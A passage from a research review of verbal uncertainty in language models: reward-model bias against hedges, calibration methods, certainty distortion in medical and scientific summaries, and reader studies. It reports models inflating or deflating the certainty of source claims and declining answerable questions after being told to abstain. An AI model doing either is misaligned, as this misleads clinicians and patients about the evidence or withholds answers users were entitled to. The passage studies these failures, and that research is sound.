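More recent reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a major ranking, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They worded the same answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one.

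All five models significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one plain, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. Training with such a model would therefore sometimes reward a flatly stated error over a tentative correct answer. (The study used only this one rather heavy hedge, so a light "probably" might cost less.)

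The researchers also added a confidence label ("low", "medium" or "high") to answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. A well-calibrated model would prefer "high" when it had picked the right answer and "low" when it hadn't. The correlation between the preferred label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for an older one.

This bias is fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between a reward model's activations for hedged and unhedged answers, and removed that component from the activations before the model computed its score. The penalty for hedging shrank in all five models. Each model then tended to score plain wording higher on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it didn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty doesn't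 seem to have made the models more accurate.

Fein and colleagues did not train chat models with these reward models, so they did not test how much of the bias reaches the text people read. The 2024 study is evidence that some of it does, and so is Zhang and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models have larger calibration error than base models. But instruction tuning involves more than preference training, so that comparison can't show whether preference training caused the larger error.

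Evidence from successive training stages is less clear. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Tülu 3 8B: one trained on example answers, one trained further on preferred and rejected answers, and the final model. They scored each on cMFG, the measure of faithful calibration on which a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the averages were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38, so preference training made no visible difference to faithfulness. Training on example answers may already have made the model very assertive, leaving preference training little room to change the score. Preference training probably raises expressed certainty, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

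### Prompts that ask for faithful hedging

The easiest remedy for an overconfident tone is to ask the model to hedge. Tao and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction helped all ten models they tested, measured by how well the wording matched the correctness of the answers. Liu, Yona and colleagues instead compared the wording with the model's internal confidence.

The researchers tested 16 models on ten question sets, including mathematics, science and common sense. With ordinary prompts, most average cMFG scores were near or below 0.5. A simple request to express uncertainty raised cMFG by up to 0.2, and its exact wording mattered little. They then tried 12 more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples, personas and promised rewards. Some helped particular models, but none helped in every case.

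Their own method, MetaFaith, uses one model to write instructions for another. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a system instruction, which the answering model receives before the question. The most successful version describes the answering model as an agent with high "metacognitive sensitivity", which in people means being good at telling when one is right, and adds examples of uncertain language. The answering model needs no training. To find out which part mattered, the researchers also tested the examples without the description. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA:

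| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedging only | Full MetaFaith instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The metacognitive description that Liu, Yona and colleagues call crucial does help, but the examples alone produce between half and about three-quarters of the gain.

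MetaFaith improved faithfulness by up to 61% and largely preserved accuracy. It worked across all ten question sets without a separate prompt for each, which is better evidence of transfer than most methods have. But uniformly vague wording can score just as high, so these averages alone can't show that the wording separates doubtful answers from secure ones. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time, but this doesn't show that the wording helped them find errors.

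The same study shows that matching a model's tone to its accuracy can produce different results from matching it to the model's internal confidence. The researchers tested Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method that others had designed to bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. Across four models and four question sets, it lowered cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that also aims at accuracy, had mixed effects and sometimes raised the score. Developers therefore have to choose a target before trying to improve a model's tone.

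### Training wording to match internal confidence

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) trains a model to choose hedges that match the consistency of its own answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built the training data as follows:

1. They sampled ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions.
2. For each answer, they measured how often the other answers did not contradict it.
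3. They converted that share into a phrase, using research on how people interpret such phrases. A share above 0.9 became "certain", 0.55 to 0.70 became "likely", 0.2 to 0.3 became "unlikely", and 0.1 or less became "impossible".
4. A second model worked the phrase into the answer.
5. They trained the original model on the hedged answers.

The procedure needs no answer key because it targets the model's consistency rather than the truth. For OLMo2 13B, an open model, cMFG on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. The model also used a wide range of phrases instead of hedging every answer the same way, and "possible" appeared in only 7% of its answers. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions.

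Some of the resulting sentences are odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the tuned model answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." In 54% of its PopQA answers, the model named a person, place or occupation and called that answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" in the same sentence. The wording faithfully reflects the model's uncertainty, because PopQA asks about many obscure people and the sampled answers varied widely. But a person with so little confidence would normally say "I don't know", and a page of such sentences would be hard to use.

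FUT also produced some unnecessary hedging. In 94 of the 932 test answers, the wording matched internal confidence less well than the original model's wording did. The largest declines were in answers the model gave consistently but worded too cautiously. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent confident errors, since it trains a model to express certainty in a wrong answer if it gives that answer consistently.

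Another approach changes the model's activations while it is answering. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared the activations for questions that a model answered in doubtful wording with those for questions it answered assertively. In each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction, $r$. The researchers then changed the activations $h$ during an answer:

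$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha r.$$

A positive $\alpha$ made the answers sound less certain, and a negative $\alpha$ made them sound more certain. A direction computed from TriviaQA questions had the same effect on answers to two other question sets. So, at least in these models, one fairly simple internal feature can control tone across different factual questions.

Ji and colleagues used this control to bring tone closer to semantic entropy, the measure of how widely the meanings of repeated answers spread. When their detector predicted a hallucination, they increased doubtful wording by an amount that depended on the gap between the model's semantic entropy and the doubt it already expressed. They averaged the results over three question sets. The figures are percentages of all questions:

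| Model | Wrong and confident, before → after | Wrong but hedged, after | Correct, before → after | Refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

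Confident errors fell in every model, with only a small loss of correct answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, most of the fall came from errors becoming hedged. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, hedged errors accounted for only about a third of the fall, and refusals accounted for most of the rest.

The researchers also tested whether the direction itself mattered by replacing it with random numbers of similar size. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced confident errors on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real direction reduced them to 19.0%. Most of the improvement on that set could therefore come from disturbing the model when an error seemed likely. The direction mattered more on NQ-Open, where it reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random numbers.

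### Training wording to match the truth

A method that aims at truth requires knowing which answers are right, and for long texts it also has to handle many claims at once. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by scoring the predictions a reader would make from the text. It defines a text as well calibrated if it leads its reader to calibrated answers to related questions.

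In one study, researchers first sampled many passages on the same topic from a model. Another model merged these into one passage with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance", based on how often each claim appeared. Training on the merged passages taught the original model to express degrees of confidence. In the next stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model wrote a passage and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

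Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this reward gives a model no reason to overstate its case. Suppose a patient has either condition A or condition B, and A is correct in 60% of such cases. A passage that leads the reader to give A a probability of 60% earns an expected reward of

$$0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4\approx -0.67.$$

If the passage sounds so sure that the reader gives A 99%, the expected reward falls to

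$$0.6\ln 0.99+0.4\ln 0.01\approx -1.85.$$

Needless doubt costs something too. A reader who gives each condition 50% would earn an expected reward of −0.69.

Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. In tests with people and with automated readers, its passages were significantly better calibrated than those of models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, a task not part of the training. This suggests that a model can learn to express useful confidence in long texts. But the model expresses some of that confidence as percentages, so the result is only partly about tone.

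Other researchers use reinforcement learning to teach models when to decline. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns $a$, declining is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below $a$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests different values of $a$. Moderate values significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

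*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives an expression of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. On its own, this rule would make "I don't know" at least as good as any answer, so something else in the training must have kept the model from declining everything. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got about 18 right and 27 wrong. The model had learned to avoid many errors, but about 60% of the answers it still gave were wrong, and a reader would need some sign other than the model's willingness to answer to tell which ones.

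### Vaguer claims in place of hedges

People who are unsure of a date sometimes give a range instead of adding "probably". Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, built a method on this habit. Suppose a model answers "When did Brexit happen?" ten times and gives 2020 six times, 2016 three times and 2019 once. (The counts are invented.) The method then works as follows:

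1. It groups answers with the same meaning and starts with the most common one, 2020.
2. It adds the answer closest in meaning, 2019, even though 2016 is more common. This keeps the set easy to describe.
3. It continues to add answers, which produces larger and larger sets.
4. A language model writes a claim for each set, such as "in 2020", "in 2019 or 2020" and "between 2016 and 2020".
5. The researchers use questions with known answers to find how large a share of the sampled answers a claim must cover to keep errors below a chosen limit.

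If $\lambda$ is that share and $R(\lambda)$ is the resulting error rate, the method aims to guarantee that

$$P\bigl(R(\lambda)\le\epsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable error rate and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The guarantee covers the average error rate on questions like those used to set $\lambda$. It doesn't apply to any single claim, and it may fail on a different kind of question.

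With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult question set. However, the scoring did not penalise vague answers, so a model could raise its accuracy by saying less. For example, "Brexit happened this century" is true but not very useful. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to make individual claims vaguer where necessary. This improved the accuracy of longer texts without training labels from the same subject area, which is some evidence that the training transfers between subjects.

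These claims contain information about the model's uncertainty, but a reader looking for hedges would miss it. "Brexit happened between 2016 and 2020" is a plain assertion, and a reader can't tell whether the model was unsure of the year or just gave less detail. Pei and Jurgens found that approximate quantities hardly lowered people's ratings of certainty, so many readers would probably notice no doubt.

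### When wording follows something other than evidence

Telling a model to be careful can make it decline questions it could have answered correctly. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested a system that relies partly on an instruction to abstain. The system got 96% to 98% of 50 test questions right, counting justified abstentions as correct. However, the versions built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined 10% of the questions they had enough information to answer. With so few questions, the 10% figure is only a rough estimate.

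A model can also change its tone on request without any new evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses a prompt that gives a model an answer and a list of target hedges, with instructions to match the hedges' level of confidence while preserving the answer's meaning. This is useful if the target comes from a good estimate of accuracy, but the result might read just as naturally if the target were badly chosen. Similarly, a negative $\alpha$ in Ji and colleagues' experiment makes a model sound surer without giving it any more information. A reader who sees only the final text can't tell whether a hedge came from a measured confidence score or from a general instruction to sound cautious.

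The user's wording may also matter. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user chose anxious words. A worried patient who asks about a serious diagnosis might therefore learn less about the odds than a calm one, even when the medical evidence is the same.

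## Certainty in generated summaries

A hedge in a summary may come from the source, unlike a hedge in an answer from memory. The tone of a summary can therefore reflect the source's certainty, changes the model made while rewriting, and the model's uncertainty about its reading of the source. Someone who sees only the summary cannot tell these apart.

### "Possible pneumonia" in three summaries

Imagine an X-ray report that lists "possible pneumonia" and "rib fracture". The radiologist was unsure about the pneumonia and sure about the fracture. A model could summarise the report in any of these ways:

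| Summary | Change from the report | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible pneumonia and a rib fracture" | None | Yes |
| "Pneumonia and a rib fracture" | The pneumonia has lost its hedge | No, it overstates the report |
| "Possible pneumonia and a possible rib fracture" | The fracture has gained a hedge | No, it understates the report |

Dropping the hedge when summarizing a possible diagnosis is certainty inflation, and it can affect treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) point out in *Possible or Definite?* that a "possible" diagnosis may require more imaging, while a definite one may lead to immediate treatment.

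An added hedge is also an error, though it is easier to excuse because caution sounds responsible. A doctor who reads "possible rib fracture" may order another scan to settle a question the radiologist had already settled. Some recent grading instructions for summaries treat added hedges as faults. The labelling guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) requires a faithful summary to keep a claim's "epistemic strength intact" and has a separate description for weakened claims. A checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) covers tentative points that have become firm decisions or facts, "and vice versa". But in the checklist from *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), four of the six questions about certainty cover only overstatement, and none specifically covers added hedges.

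A hedge can also come from the model's doubt about what the report means. If the report firmly diagnosed "PNA" and the model was unsure that this stood for pneumonia, it might write "possible pneumonia." A reader would take the doubt to be the radiologist's. Writing "The report appears to diagnose pneumonia" would make clear that the doubt is about what the report means.

Hedges in a source text may not reflect real doubt. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, distinguishes appropriate expressions of uncertainty from evasive wording meant to avoid commitment, and notes that radiologists may hedge defensively. The word "possible" alone doesn't show which kind of hedge it is, so a model's summary has to keep the word to be faithful.

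### How often rewriting changes certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (June 2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues measured how often models change the certainty of a text in tasks that should preserve its meaning. If $c$ is how sure a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change between a source $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$ is

$$\delta(x_o,x_M)=c(x_M)-c(x_o).$$

If readers take "possible pneumonia" as 50% certain and "pneumonia" as 95% certain, dropping "possible" gives a $\delta$ of 0.45. The researchers define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites in which $\delta$ is not zero, so it counts both increases and decreases in certainty.

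The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts in each pair directly, because existing classifiers that scored texts separately gave most of them high scores and missed small differences. They labeled the texts A and B, without indicating which was the original. The model chose one of five answers ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts favored different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

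To validate this measure, they collected judgements on 240 pairs from 129 people. These annotators often disagreed about whether a rewrite sounded surer than its source, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.34 between a typical annotator's verdicts and the average of the others. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a group of readers, but it can't predict how one reader will interpret a particular sentence.

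The main tests used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of which contained an epistemic marker. Five models paraphrased the findings and rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. They also paraphrased the radiology sentences and simplified them for patients. These are the rates of certainty distortion, in percent:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
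|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The highest rates of changed certainty, around 75%, come from news-style rewriting and include changes in both directions. Gemini made 49% of its news-style rewrites more certain than the source and about 27% less certain. The rates also include slight differences, many of which people would probably dispute. By the same measure, human-written news texts about the same findings differed from their sources 23.9% of the time, but the comparison is loose because the journalists may have had more context and other aims.

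Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, but on scientific findings, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did both roughly equally often. On radiology sentences, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

A tentative sentence has more room to become more certain, so some of this imbalance could reflect the choice of sources. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty texts. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the low-certainty texts but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the high-certainty ones.

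The researchers asked models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim and how strongly. The replies had no meaningful correlation with the changes in certainty, so a surer rewrite is not good evidence that the model considers the claim true. The models may instead be following genre conventions, such as the confident style of science journalism. In the news rewrites, Claude and Gemini often used openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered".

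A model can also change the certainty of a claim when its summary replaces a number with a word. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested nine models by giving them samples from known probability distributions and asking them to choose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but they did not reliably choose phrases expressing greater likelihood for higher probabilities. Giving them the exact likelihood did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, although GPT-5.4 was among them.

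Text can pass through a model more than once, for example when someone summarises a summary. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Radiology sentences contained about three times as many epistemic markers per 100 words as the scientific findings, so they may have had more hedges left to remove.

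Larger models reduced distortion in some cases but did not eliminate it. In news-style rewriting, the distortion rate was 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4 also lowered certainty more often (31% of its news-style rewrites) than it raised it (15%).

### Whole documents

Summarising a document is more complex than rewriting a single sentence because the model also has to select and merge claims. Belem and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on 500 academic abstracts and 800 radiology reports, using a judge that first matched each claim in the source with its counterpart in the output. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims from abstracts, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For the radiology reports, it changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. The researchers have not validated this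 version of the judge against human ratings and describe the results as initial evidence.

Summaries can remove many hedges without making a text more assertive. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, compared transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos with summaries by Qwen2-7B, an older model. Words that express certainty and words that express doubt were both less frequent in the summaries. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I wonder", fell from about 46 to 9 per 1,000 words, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" became more frequent. The speakers' hesitation largely disappeared, but a reader looking only for added boosters such as "definitely" or "clearly" would not have noticed.

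### Clinical notes

Du and colleagues tested document summaries in more detail in June 2026. They built a benchmark of 1,200 clinical documents, including hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. The documents contain 9,184 annotated pairs of a finding and the cue that qualifies it. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the finding is "pulmonary embolism" and the cue is "cannot be excluded".

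Each cue belongs to one of five levels:

- certainly absent ("no", "denies")
- probably present ("likely")
- possibly present ("possible", "may")
- undetermined ("unclear")
- mentioned only as something to check ("rule out").

A rule-based program extracted the pairs, so that language models would not help write the labels used to grade them. Two of the researchers reviewed 891 pairs and judged 82% of them correct on average. Nearly one label in five may therefore be wrong, which limits the precision of the results.

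Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b each rewrote every document as a handoff summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. Without special instructions, they kept between 33% and 55% of the findings. They preserved the original level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of the findings they kept. They stated another 38% to 45% as definite, dropping the words that had marked them as uncertain.

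Gemini's handoff summaries included about 50 of every 100 findings in the source. Of these, about 23 kept their original certainty and 19 were reworded as definite. Leaving out the other 50 isn't necessarily a mistake, since any summary has to omit something, but readers can't tell from its tone what is missing.

The rates for "possible" may differ from these averages because about 35% of the annotated cues are plain negations such as "no" and "negative for". If a model drops one of these, it reverses the finding rather than making it sound more certain. The researchers report over-hedging in only 1% to 2% of retained findings, but this excludes the most obvious kind, such as turning "rib fracture" into "possible rib fracture", because the benchmark has no level for findings that are definitely present.

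Models could distort some claims because they misunderstand the cues. When the researchers gave Gemini definitions of the five levels and a short passage, it chose the right level 78% of the time. They conclude that the main problem is preserving uncertainty, not recognising it. But Gemini had more trouble with "possible" cues than with any other level, so misunderstanding may still explain part of the loss.

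These error rates are far above the 2% to 5% that Belem and colleagues found in whole radiology reports, even though both studies included Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the gap probably arises because Du and colleagues counted only findings with a cue, while Belem and colleagues counted all matched sentences, including plain ones with no hedge to lose. The studies also differ in their documents, tasks and scoring. The rate among hedged findings is more relevant to someone worried about lost hedges, but neither study provides a precise figure for ordinary summaries.

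General quality scores can miss such changes. Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and every combination of task and instruction scored around 82%. For *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (2025), four neuroradiologists each reviewed 30 summaries. They said the summary represented the report very or extremely well in 83% of responses, but noted overemphasised findings in 12% and underemphasised ones in 18%. Emphasis differs from certainty, but these ratings are another reason to check for both overstated and understated certainty. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, used ratings and readability as its main outcomes, neither of which directly measures whether simplified reports keep words such as "possible".

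### Conclusions that become broader

A summary can include a hedge and still overstate a finding. In Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), one abstract reported that patients who took aspirin after hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than those who took enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this as "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" for preventing such clots. Despite the cautious "suggests", the summary turns a result about the patients in a trial into a general statement about two drugs.

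Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- made an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- described a result in the present tense
- recommended an action.

They then checked whether a summary added such a conclusion when the source had none. This measures how broadly a summary states a finding, rather than its tone. The tense rule is strict, since many readers would see little difference between a finding that coffee "did not" increase irregular heartbeats and one that it "does not".

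In the study, ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Summaries by six of them were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to state generalised conclusions. For ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek, such conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the abstracts, depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

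Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*. A model's summary had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion, but that doesn't make such conclusions five times as common. If 30% of the expert summaries contained one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share. The experts were writing for other specialists, and press officers might have generalised more.

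Newer models have replaced all ten, and the evidence about their successors is less direct. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated general scientific claims higher than laypeople and scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims where people did not. This suggests the tendency could persist, although rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) recommends using model-written simplifications as drafts, because an expert still has to check how broad and how strong their claims are.

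Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude to summarise science, but their result may not apply to other models or tasks. Belem and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of about three-quarters of scientific findings when it rewrote them as news.

### Asking for accuracy

Telling a model to be accurate can make its summaries worse. In tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, a prompt telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. On 100 medical abstracts, the share of ChatGPT-4o's summaries with such a conclusion rose from 65% to 80%, and DeepSeek's rose from 46% to 87%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies might have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something find it harder to ignore.

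An instruction that specifically mentions uncertainty works better. Du and colleagues told models to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and preserve hedged statements instead of turning them into definite claims. The figures are percentages of the findings that remained in the output, without and with this guarding instruction:

| Model | Task | Original certainty kept | Became definite |
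|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Handoff summary | 43.3 → 62.5 | 41.9 → 24.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patient rewrite | 33.6 → 43.4 | 45.0 → 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Handoff summary | 45.6 → 62.5 | 38.1 → 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Patient rewrite | 39.0 → 46.1 | 42.7 → 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Handoff summary | 44.4 → 56.2 | 37.9 → 29.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Patient rewrite | 37.8 → 47.7 | 42.8 → 34.4 |

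The instruction helped in all six cases, but even in the best results, more than a third of the retained findings were stated with the wrong level of certainty or otherwise altered. It helped less with patient rewrites than with handoff summaries, which is worrying because a patient is less likely than a doctor to question a diagnosis that sounds definite.

Belem and colleagues obtained a similar result by adding instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. Together, these instructions lowered average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news-style rewrites. The instruction about certainty also made overstatements and understatements about equally common, so users of such a prompt can no longer assume that most of the remaining errors are overstatements.

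Studies conflict on the effect of making a model's output less random. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that the least random setting increased certainty distortion in every model they tested. Temperature may affect the scope of a claim differently from its certainty, or its effect may depend on the models and tasks.

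### What a summary's tone can reveal

An assertive sentence in a summary may be wrong because the source hedged the claim, in which case a hedged sentence would have been accurate. Whether assertive or hedged sentences are wrong more often depends partly on how many claims the source hedged. For example, a summary might include all 40 findings from a source that hedged 20 and stated 20 firmly. If the model drops the hedge from 40% of the hedged findings and adds one to 10% of the firm ones, the summary has 26 assertive statements, of which 8 are wrong (31%), and 14 hedged ones, of which 2 are wrong (14%). The 40% is close to what Du and colleagues found, but the 10% is a guess.

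If the source has 80 firm findings instead of 20, the same error rates give the opposite result. The summary has 80 assertive statements, of which 8 are wrong (10%), and 20 hedged ones, of which 8 are wrong (40%). Readers usually don't know how many claims the source hedged, so even those who knew the error rates could not tell from tone alone which sentences to distrust.

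## How readers and automated judges respond to confident wording

Experiments on confident wording measure both how much readers rely on a model's answers and how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. These two measures are easy to confuse. Suppose readers accept 90% of a model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If hedged wording lowers those figures to 70% and 50%, readers rely on the model less, but the gap is still 20 points. If it instead lowers them to 88% and 40%, the gap grows to 48 points because readers are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

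### Hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. They could also open the assistant's links or search the internet.

One group saw answers without hedges. Two other groups saw the same answers, but half of them began with a hedge. For one group the hedge was in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for the other it was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no assistant. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

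When the assistant used first-person hedges, participants agreed with it less often (74.8%, down from 80.9%) and more of their final answers were correct (72.8%, up from 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The assistant was wrong half the time, which helps explain why people without it did slightly better, with 74.2% of their answers correct.

An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the assistant got right from those it got wrong. These are the estimated rates of agreement, in percent:

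| Answers | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5 | 67.0 | 21.5 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8 | 67.2 | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1 | 52.0 | 31.1 |

Both kinds of hedge reduced agreement with right and wrong answers, but more so with wrong ones. First-person hedges reduced agreement with right answers by only 3 points, while impersonal ones reduced it by nearly 12. With only eight questions, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

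The hedges were placed at random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They also rejected more of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge, so the hedges may have made them more careful in general.

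A pilot with only six participants gives weak support for the same conclusion. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that people opened an answer's source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the assistant. They rated their willingness at 2.91 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no hedges and 3.36 in the group that saw impersonal ones. A developer who wants people to keep using a product therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they helped users most.

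### What models know and what readers think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. The 301 participants read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a GPT-4o model and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were multiple-choice exam items and short trivia questions, mostly outside the participants' expertise.

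When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than chance. The models' own token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

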